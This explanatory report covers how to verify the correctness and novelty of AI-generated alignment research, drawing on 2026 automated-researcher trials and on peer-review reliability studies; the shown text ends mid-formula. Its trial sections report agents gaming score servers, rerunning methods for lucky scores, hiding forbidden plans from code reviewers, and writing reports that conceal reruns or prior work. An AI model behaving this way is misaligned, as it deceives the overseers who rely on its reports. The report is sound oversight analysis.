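# Checking the Correctness and Novelty of AI-Generated Alignment Research

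## What has to be verified when an AI system reports an alignment result?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to find out when they don't. Most of it is experimental machine learning. Researchers train a language model in a particular way, test how it behaves, sometimes look inside its network, and report what they found. A smaller part is mathematics, and another part is argument about dangers that nobody can test yet. Typical subjects are models that deceive, flatter their users (sycophancy), or cheat on their training tasks (reward hacking).

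Automating this research means giving those steps to AI agents. OpenAI made that a formal goal in 2023, with a team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) summarised the plan as solving alignment for superintelligent systems within four years, by first building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of about human level and then using it to solve the rest of the problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues built working prototypes, agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on an open research problem. An automated researcher is an agent that does this and reports its results with little human direction.

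AI agents write reports faster than people can read them, so somebody has to decide which ones to believe. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) points out that errors in alignment research can do more harm than errors elsewhere in AI. If ordinary engineering goes wrong, the training run fails and the team tries again, but if the argument for deploying a powerful model contains a critical flaw, there may be no second try.

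### Four kinds of claim

An automated researcher can report that a score improved. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its agents had raised a metric called "performance gap recovered" to 0.97, where two human researchers had reached 0.23. When a strong model learns from a weaker model's answers, this metric is the fraction of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full potential that the training recovers. A score claim is correct if the number is right and the agent obtained it in the way it described.

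A mechanism claim goes further by explaining a behaviour. Carlsmith's example is work by Jack Lindsey and colleagues on the internal circuits of a language model. In one case, the model's written reasoning did not reflect how it reached its answer; internally, it had worked backward to decide which false answer to give. The researchers tested this explanation by intervening on the internal features they thought were responsible. A mechanism claim is correct only if the measurements are accurate and the rival explanations fail.

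Theorem claims are about what follows from stated definitions. In 2024, for example, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to formalise when a defender can protect a model against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make the model misbehave on chosen inputs. A theorem in this area would be that a defender can always succeed for a certain class of models, under a given definition of attack and defence.

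Finally, an agent can report that a model is safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, and measured the results on public safety benchmarks. An improvement on those benchmarks supports only a score claim. The claim that the model is safer also covers all the situations the benchmarks leave out, so a reader can accept the score claim and still doubt the safety claim.

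### A true result can be old, and a new one false

Each of these reports may make two claims. A correctness claim is that a result is true and supports the conclusion drawn from it. A novelty claim is that the idea or result is absent from earlier work. If an agent reinvents a training trick from a 2019 paper and measures its effect accurately, the result is correct but not novel. A result can also be novel but incorrect. For example, an agent whose code leaks the test answers into the training data may report a gain that nobody has reported before, because nobody else made that mistake.

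Checking correctness requires the code, the data, the logs and a fresh run, while checking novelty requires the earlier literature. The fresh run should ideally use a held-out test, meaning an evaluation that the researcher could not see or optimise against. Even a thorough literature search will not expose a bug, and a result can replicate many times without being new. A single earlier paper refutes a novelty claim, but no search can fully prove one, because it might have missed something. If the earlier work was done independently, it also makes the result more likely to be correct, whereas a surprising new finding has no such support.

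### Measuring a reviewer

Any check, whether by a person or a program, makes two kinds of mistake, and a separate number describes each. The detection rate is the share of truly flawed results that a reviewer flags. The false alarm rate is the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly flags. What a reader can conclude from an acceptance depends on a third number, the base rate, which is the share of flawed results in the pile to begin with. Take a reviewer with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20%, and 1,000 results to review:

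| Base rate of flaws | Flawed results flagged | Sound results flagged | Results accepted | Flawed among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| 50% | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 500 | 100 (20%) |

The reviewer is equally skilled in both rows, but an accepted result is about seven times as likely to be flawed in the lower row. In the upper row, more than two thirds of the alarms are false, which wastes a good deal of time.

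Rates of cheating and false reporting in AI-written research can be high, and they vary with the difficulty of the task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for impossible coding tasks: Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. These tasks are extreme by design, and much of this cheating is still easy to catch. But a reviewer with a good record on easy tasks should not expect the work they accept on hard tasks to be as good.

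Reviewer reliability is how closely independent reviews of the same work agree. It is separate from the ability to detect errors, since two reviewers who accept everything agree perfectly but detect none.

### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks and proxies

How well a reviewer can do depends on the task. Tasks range from "crisp" to "fuzzy", terms that Leike proposed and that Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define. On a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a research paper implies.

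Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge: few people could write down what makes a picture contain a bus, but everyone recognises buses. The dangerous tasks are those that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise, where human judgement is systematically flawed. A team can reduce random errors by averaging the judgements of more reviewers, but if the reviewers all err in the same direction, adding more only makes the team more confident in the wrong answer.

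Alignment has many fuzzy tasks because researchers cannot measure the thing they care about. An engineer who wants a more capable model can train one, run a benchmark and adjust. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but cannot give it that chance to find out. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, which include honesty tests, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming), readings of the model's internal states, and experiments on weaker models. Each can produce a precise number, but how much researchers can infer from it about the deployed model is a fuzzy judgement.

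Charlie Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), describes this as a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. Someone who wants an AI that makes money can score it on a virtual trading account, then a real one, then the value of a whole company. The risk rises gradually, and even the last step allows a few attempts. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the catastrophe, while the safe tests may not track what matters. Griffin leaves open whether anyone can find alignment tasks between these extremes.

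Some work that looks crisp also involves fuzzy judgments. An agent that runs automated red teaming has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret ambiguous transcripts and what to include in the summary. Code review would not flag problems with any of these decisions.

### Is checking research easier than producing it?

If judging research takes people much less effort than producing it, they can leave the production to machines and spend their time judging. Leike, in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), argues that it does, and that evaluation is easier than production in much of life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers compare phones they could not build, and employers assess staff in a fraction of the time the work takes. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, adds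 the example of Sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. For research, Leike cites NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet separate committees agreed on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time. That figure measures reviewer reliability, and Leike concedes that it leaves open whether the accepted papers advance knowledge.

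Leike's other argument is harder to dismiss. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to produce, a human who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it again independently. Doubts about whether people can check AI-generated research therefore also apply to science done by humans.

Leike also appeals to computer science, where most researchers believe that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. This is limited support for the idea that checking is easier in general, because these problems belong to the class NP, which by definition includes only problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. Outside NP, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. A reviewer can reject any program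 that doesn't obviously halt, and much of the disagreement is about how much of the problem this policy solves.

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), John Wentworth thinks a client's ability to check an expert's work is limited. The essay uses a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. An expert who wants to keep such a client can hand over something that looks right. The client then doesn't know that anything has failed, and so doesn't try to find the problem and fix it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) extends the point to household goods, claiming that almost any object in the house turns out, when researched, to be worse than it needed to be in ways the buyer never noticed. Readers of the essay fairly replied that a flawed refrigerator is still far better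 than one the buyer could have built. That reply is weaker where a single unnoticed flaw can make the whole purchase worthless.

One of those readers also located the disagreement more precisely than either side had, by dividing hard-to-check work into two groups. In the first, the reviewer knows they are unsure and can reject the work or ask for an explanation. Leike's rule of discarding whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate handles this group. In the second, the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The reader thought this was rare with a good reviewer, while Wentworth thinks it is normal. People can find out how rare it is by measuring the reviewer's detection rate.

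Training may lower that rate. A commenter on Leike's earlier essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022) objected that developers who select for research that looks promising to reviewers also select for research that fools those reviewers. Leike accepts a version of this objection. He says that any proxy for research quality fails under enough optimisation, though some stay useful for a while, and that work built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest work.

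### Judging the output and judging the process

Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating a piece of work by its output from evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can evaluate a string theory textbook's output by reading the chapters and trying to follow the physics, or evaluate the process by asking who wrote the book and how the publisher reviewed it. Most real judgements mix the two. A detective believes a detailed, consistent alibi partly because of the detail and partly because the suspect seems unlikely to be able to invent it. The same alibi would be much weaker evidence coming from a superintelligence, which could more easily invent it.

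Experience with human colleagues is a poor guide to checking the work of AI systems. A manager's code review may catch innocent bugs and miss deliberate ones, but it works well enough because the manager has good reason to think that the employee is trying. There is less reason to think this of AI systems. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) reports that they tend to oversell results, leave out problems, and claim to have finished when the work plainly is not done, mostly on larger and harder tasks. A reader who has only the finished report therefore has to examine it more strictly than they would a colleague's, or get evidence about the process in some other way.

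### The dispute applied to the four claims

Leike's position is strongest on claims about scores, because a reviewer can rerun the winning method without repeating the long search that found it. A rerun exposes an invented number immediately, but it also reproduces any flaw in the test, so the reviewer has to know which flaws to look for. Leike himself notes, for example, that a malicious system can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness during training, and that a reviewer who has never heard of this trick will approve the code. Evidence about the process helps here, especially a record of which data the agent saw and how many attempts it made before reporting the best one.

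The advantage shrinks for claims about mechanisms. Wentworth describes reading a paper claiming that a certain protein mediates the inflammatory response during skull surgery. A reader can look for manipulated statistics or clumsily invented data, but cannot tell from the paper alone whether the result is basically right. Alignment researchers are better placed than surgeons because, as Carlsmith notes, they can manipulate a model's internals directly and run new experiments at computer speed. But a reviewer still has to think of an experiment that could show the explanation is wrong, and doing that is itself research.

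For theorem claims, a machine can settle the central question of whether the proof is valid. A proof checker accepts only proofs that follow from the axioms, so nobody needs to trust or even understand the system that wrote the proof. Wentworth's objection then applies to the premises. If an AI gave a buyer a flawless proof that one refrigerator best serves the buyer's long-term values, the buyer still could not tell whether the proof makes the right assumptions about those values. "Backdoor" and "defence" are easier to define than a person's values, but choosing the definitions is still a fuzzy task that the checker cannot help with.

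Leike's argument applies least well to safety claims. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's work. Leike instead argues for automation on the grounds that people will still be able to read and understand what a human-level automated researcher does, and that several areas of alignment now have usable metrics. These include the performance gap recovered and automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Such metrics turn safety claims into score claims, which people can check, but they don't establish what a score implies about the safety of a deployed model. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in that inference could go unnoticed even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone.

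Carlsmith would look for some of the missing evidence in the process that produced the result. For example, if reviewers can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one, check whether it stays reliable on level two, and treat that as evidence about level three. This method fails if the model is deliberately controlling what its examiners see, so anyone who relies on it for a safety claim first needs grounds to rule that out.

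## What have automated alignment researchers claimed, and did the claims hold up?

Anthropic reported two large trials of automated alignment researchers in April and August 2026, and the agents outscored human researchers in both. The April result shrank when the team tried the agents' methods in other settings. The August result has held up better, partly because the team kept the agents from accessing some of its tests. Outside groups have also tested agents on general AI research. Those agents did much worse, and some of their reports were misleading.

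### April: a weak teacher and a strong student

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak language model supervises the training of a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face with very capable AI, training a system that is better at the task than they are. Wen and colleagues used two open Qwen models, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

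The researchers first train the teacher on examples with correct labels. The teacher then labels a new set of examples, with plenty of mistakes. The student learns from those labels without seeing the correct ones, and takes a test on fresh examples. To find out how well the student could have done, the researchers also train a copy of it on correct labels. The metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three accuracies:

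PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − teacher)

In a hypothetical example, the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time. A student that reaches 75% using only the teacher's labels has recovered 15 of the 20 points, a PGR of 0.75. As EleutherAI points out, a student that copies its teacher perfectly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A student that does worse than its teacher scores below 0. Wen and colleagues chose these two models partly because the gap between them was wide. With a narrow gap, small random differences in accuracy would become large differences in PGR.

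Two of the researchers set the human baseline, a PGR of 0.23, by spending seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The team then started nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6 with its own workspace. The agents could post findings to a shared forum, exchange code, and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. After five days and a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, the best method had reached a PGR of 0.97.

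People could still understand the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.78, corrects the teacher's labels using patterns in its mistakes. It estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of examples, combines that estimate with the untrained student's predictions, and trains the student on the corrected labels. It then uses the improved student to correct the labels again.

The human and agent scores are less comparable than they look. The researchers spent 14 person-days tuning methods that others had invented, while the agents spent 800 hours searching for better ones. The agents also had some human help, because the team gave each of them a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and finished at almost three times the human score instead of four times.

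A more serious problem is that the agents could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked. They never had direct access to the correct labels, but an agent that receives enough scores can keep whatever happens to work on those particular test questions. Strictly, then, 0.97 is not a held-out result. Wen and colleagues concede that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning a set that researchers use to choose between versions of a method.

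### The April methods in new settings

To test whether the ideas depended on the chat data, the team applied two of them to new tasks: checking answers to maths problems and checking computer code. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better idea scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic puts at twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but hurt performance on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this idea relies heavily on the student's untrained guesses, which are much less accurate for code.

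The 0.94 on maths is the best evidence in the April study that the agents found something real, because luck on chat questions would not carry over to maths. The code results are a good reason not to call either idea a general solution.

The team next tested one idea in production, on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tried in production. The team suspects the gain was small because its implementation made the model choose between two replies immediately, without reasoning first. That may well be right, but nobody has yet shown that any of the April methods improves a production model.

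The agents also gamed the score. Wen and colleagues describe four types of gaming:

- exploiting accidental patterns in the datasets
- keeping models that had been lucky with their random seeds
- extracting correct answers from the scoring server
- running the code to be judged, which made the teacher unnecessary

The authors had not predicted any of these exploits, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, around ten across hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected and says the gaming does not invalidate the results.

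For maths and code, Wen and colleagues had set aside extra questions that were harder or came from a different source, which should have exposed methods that only worked on the original data. Methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those questions too, presumably because the questions contained the same patterns. The team therefore recommends testing agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

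### August: ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much broader trial, covering ten failures, including power seeking and privacy violation. The earlier blog version had a bolder title, which included "reliably" and left out "well-characterized". The new title describes the work better because public benchmarks already measure all ten failures.

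For each failure, the team picked three to five benchmarks and a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed the failure. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and received a score. The agents had to describe each method before seeing its result, and a second model checked the code. Across all runs, the agents produced 1,601 methods.

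A method's score on each benchmark is the fraction it closes of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The team combined the scores with a geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, so an agent had to make progress on every benchmark to score above 0. For example, a method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0.

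According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues then ran three further tests:

| Test | What was new | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark | Questions and scenarios that the agents never saw | The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on all ten failures |
| Behavioural audit | Conversations of up to five turns, in which a model invents scenarios to provoke the failure | Less misbehaviour on almost every failure and conversation length |
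| Larger models | Models 1.8 to 4.7 times the size | The gains persisted |

These are better tests than the April study had, because the agents could not optimise against them. However, the criterion of beating the untrained model is easy to meet, since a small gain is enough. The held-out benchmarks are also close to the original problem by design. For deception, the agents worked on models that lie under pressure, and the team deliberately excluded cases where a model lies because it was instructed to from the held-out test. The result supports the claim that one kind of lying became less common, but it provides little evidence about honesty in general.

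The claim that the methods did no damage elsewhere is weaker. Anthropic writes in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but Chen and colleagues write that the methods "largely" preserve them. The team tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, and disqualified a method only if it scored clearly worse than the untrained model after allowing for sampling error. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. Instruction-following fell for all ten reported methods, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points, which is large enough for a customer to notice.

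The human comparison involved 28 researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. But the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, while an agent whose method failed the check could try another. Chen and colleagues say for this reason that it is not a direct comparison.

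The figures Anthropic highlights for deception make the agents' advantage over human researchers look larger than it was. Anthropic compares the agents' best methods, which closed 85% of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average of proposals from six people, which closed 20%. It also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas help the agents. They started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups reached similar scores, and the team concludes that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That is plausible for this kind of task, where people have already chosen the failure to work on, built the benchmarks and published the main techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used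 a single published technique.

### Why the best of 150 scores is too high

The agents' result for each failure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this inflates the figure, because luck affects every score and probably raised the top one a lot.

Imagine 150 methods that are all equally good, each closing exactly 50% of the safety gap. Random variation in training and testing moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A single method has only a 2% chance of scoring 60% or more. Among 150 methods, the chance that at least one does so is 97%. The expected top score depends on how many methods there are to choose from:

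| Methods tried | True performance | Expected top score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 50% | 56% |
| 150 | 50% | 63% |

If one team reports the best of 150 results and another reports the best of six, the first will appear to lead by seven points even though neither has a better method. Real methods differ in quality, so the winner is usually both lucky and better than average. If true quality also varied with a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner would score about 69% on average while its true performance was about 59%, so half of its lead over the average method would be luck.

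The remedy is to score the winner again on a test that was not used to choose it. The held-out benchmarks are such a test for the top-ranked methods. But the team used the held-out scores to choose among the leading methods for the audits and the larger models, so for the chosen methods only the audits are an unbiased test. The bias affects the size of the agents' lead over people, but it cannot explain why the gains appeared again in audits that nobody had used for selection.

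### The cheating that the monitor found

After the runs, Claude Opus 4.8 read the full record of each of the 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a luckier score, exploiting the bias described above. In 10 cases it had built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in 8 it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that approved the code. Some cases fall into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

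The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught, and nobody knows the monitor's detection rate. If it catches half of all cheating and never raises a false alarm, the true count is about 78. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. That argument won't hold if later models reveal less. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more intent on its score could tamper with the evaluation itself.

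### Aligning a stronger model

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one, an arrangement that developers may eventually want. They had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training on alignment-relevant data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

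That is close, and the winning solution used only about 2,400 training examples. Anthropic calls it roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its own production procedure. But Sonnet 5 only had to fix ten failures, and the team measured those same ten, while a released model's training has to cover everything its users might do with it. The agent was also optimising its score on the behavioural audit, which the main experiment had kept untouched as the final test, so the 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on that audit. The team did not check whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is a normal part of building a model like this.

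### Tests on open-ended research

All of these tasks had a score that a computer could calculate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups the April study with other tasks of this type and describes a test for research that has no such score. The test used the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the input to a model for tabular data has drifted from the data it was trained on. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of API credit and plenty of computing time to produce a paper on each question. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

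The two papers received grades of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the original authors. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests, then presented the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the paper's reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

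Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented any experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied code to reproduce every result in their papers. Rerunning that code would have confirmed the numbers but not the conclusion, which did not follow from them.

The agents also had AI reviewers to consult, and their own reviewing subagent rejected the drafts every time. Its criticisms overlapped with the human experts', but the agents usually responded by adding caveats and continued in the same direction. The rejections don't show that the AI reviewer was reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

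Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model does not seem to explain them.

The research group Epoch AI ran a test that falls between the two types, because agents had a score to beat but no known way to reach it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch AI asked agents to invent a technique for improving a trained model, and compared their results with a recent human invention that the models had never seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no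 real improvement.

Both agents implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Both recognised in their logs that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report, while Sol left them out. Both agents also described their new mechanisms at length, although these did very little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

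Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better, but still fell short of its result. The best of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its method on a partial reconstruction of the published technique but did not disclose this in its report, so a reader who trusted the report would have thought the method was new.

Epoch AI's agents misled their readers, while those of Kirgis and colleagues did not. One possible reason is that Epoch AI gave its agents a number to beat, which they could do by luck, whereas luck cannot improve an author's review. This is a guess, because the two tests used different models and only a handful of runs.

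### Claims that remain untested

Nearly all of this evidence concerns scores. None of the four studies asked an agent to prove a theorem about alignment, so they offer nothing comparable to the recent AI proofs in mathematics. Claims about why methods work have received only slightly more attention. The August agents had to explain why each method should work, and the team checked that the code matched the description, but a method can work for reasons other than the one the agent gave.

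For safety claims, the August audits come closest, because they test behaviour in situations nobody had written down in advance. They cover ten known failures in conversations of at most five turns. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and others may appear only when a model works on a task for days. In both cases, an agent that improves its score by trial and error lacks the feedback it needs.

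Anthropic released the code for both studies, but no independent group appears to have published a replication of either headline result by early December 2026. In the August study, Claude models invented the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating, and ran and graded the audits. A team could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about the scores by rerunning the winning methods with new random seeds and having people or another company's models grade the results.

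## How reliable are expert human reviewers?

Owen and Bye concluded that a person would have to check AI-generated research carefully, and Kirgis and colleagues relied on one expert to grade each paper. The value of such checks depends on how often experts agree about the same work and how many of its errors they find. Researchers have measured both, mostly at machine learning conferences and medical journals. Reviewers there agree only weakly, and in experiments they found between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

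### Two committees, the same papers

The most direct test of agreement is to have two groups of experts review the same papers separately. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe how they did this at NeurIPS in 2014, when they chaired the conference's review process. They divided the reviewers at random into two groups and gave both groups about a tenth of the submissions. For the 166 papers that completed the process, the decisions were:

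| | Committee 1 accepted | Committee 1 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepted | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejected | 21 | 101 |

The committees disagreed on 43 papers, or 26%. Each accepted 43 or 44 papers, and only 22 were on both lists.

*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2021 repeat of the experiment with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23%, which matches the 77% agreement that Leike cites. Two committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on 35%.

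The 77% agreement rate is less reassuring for anyone relying on an acceptance. Both committees accepted 99 papers, while only one committee accepted another 203, so about half of the accepted list would have changed with different reviewers. Overall agreement is higher because the committees rejected most papers, and many of those rejections overlapped. The 77% also counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers.

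Some of the disagreements were close calls. Committees could mark a decision as one that might go the other way, and if these cases count as agreement, the disagreement rate falls from 23% to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions. The committees agreed least about the best work. One chose 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other chose 25, with only three in common.

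Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency in 2014 to the reviewers' scores. Their model splits each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper. With severity removed, shared quality and personal opinion contributed almost equally to the variation in scores (variances of 1.28 and 1.27).

Cortes and Lawrence also tested whether review scores predicted citations. Among 414 accepted papers, scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher-scoring ones attracted more citations. They conclude that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence, though, and an incorrect paper can be influential.

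### Journals and grants

Journal reviewers are no more reliable. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean reliability of .34, where 1 is perfect agreement. So about a third of the variation in ratings reflected differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on, and the rest was disagreement.

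Even .34 may be too high, because the larger studies in the collection reported lower agreement. Giving those studies more weight lowers the mean to .23. Bornmann and colleagues therefore consider studies that report high agreement less credible than those reporting low agreement.

For grant applications, *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* cites single-reviewer agreement figures of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences, and 0.23 for medical research. It also cites two studies that found higher agreement. One of them modelled some of the complexities of the review process and arrived at 0.80, so the result depends heavily on the method of calculation.

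Better matching of reviewers to applications may not increase agreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian research funders. They tested whether agreement was associated with factors such as the reviewers' experience and expertise, their similarity to one another, and the research area. Several associations were statistically significant, but most were small.

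### Five years of ratings at ICLR

The most recent evidence comes from ICLR, another large machine learning conference, whose ratings are public. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) studied reviewers' first ratings, given before most of the discussion with authors and colleagues. Over five years, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

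The paper counts in the table below are real, and the correlations are estimates from a model fitted to ICLR's ratings. The last two columns are simulated because nobody repeated the review process. The simulation creates papers of known quality, gives them ratings as noisy as ICLR's, and accepts the 32% with the highest average ratings.

| ICLR | Reviewed papers (counted) | Correlation of two readings (estimated) | Accepted papers that belong in the top 32% (simulated) | Top-tenth papers rejected (simulated) |
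|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,833 | 0.27 | 67.5% | 13% |
| 2024 | 6,954 | 0.23 | 65.7% | 15% |
| 2025 | 11,423 | 0.22 | 64.8% | 16% |
| 2026 | 18,791 | 0.20 | 63.9% | 17% |
| 2027 | 40,458 | 0.19 | 58.5% | 25% |

The correlation fell between 2023 and 2025 because different papers' ratings moved closer together, which makes papers harder to rank even if reviewers disagree no more than before. The variance between papers fell from 0.73 to 0.49, while the variance among one paper's ratings fell only from 2.27 to 2.05. Clear accepts became rarer, and by 2025 about six ratings in ten were one of the two marginal scores on either side of the acceptance threshold. Since reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025, the ratings do not support the explanation that reviewers became careless as submissions grew. We cannot tell from the ratings whether the papers had really become more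 alike or reviewers had become reluctant to give high scores.

The sharper fall in the simulated results for 2027 comes mainly from two other changes. ICLR reduced its rating scale from six levels to four, and the average number of reviews per paper dropped from 3.9 to 3.1. In the simulation, these changes account for 4.7 of the 5.4 points lost between 2026 and 2027, and the noisier ratings account for the other 0.7. With three reviews on a four-level scale, about a fifth of all papers tie at the acceptance line.

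*The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) studied ICLR from 2017 to 2025 and found no robust trend in how often two committees would disagree. This is compatible with the findings of Arbuzov and colleagues, because Huang used final scores, after discussion, and they also find no trend in those. Only the first, more independent ratings became less informative. The size of that decline is somewhat uncertain, since the ratings for different years come from slightly different points in the review process. The 2027 ratings, for example, date from early in the discussion period.

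### How many reviewers would be enough?

A team can compensate for noisy reviewers by averaging more of them. Suppose each rating is the paper's quality plus an error, with independent errors for different reviewers. Let N be the noise, the variance of the errors divided by the variance of quality. The correlation between two single reviews is then

reliability of one review = 1 / (1 + N)

Averaging k reviews divides the variance of the error by k and leaves the variance of quality unchanged, so N becomes N/k:

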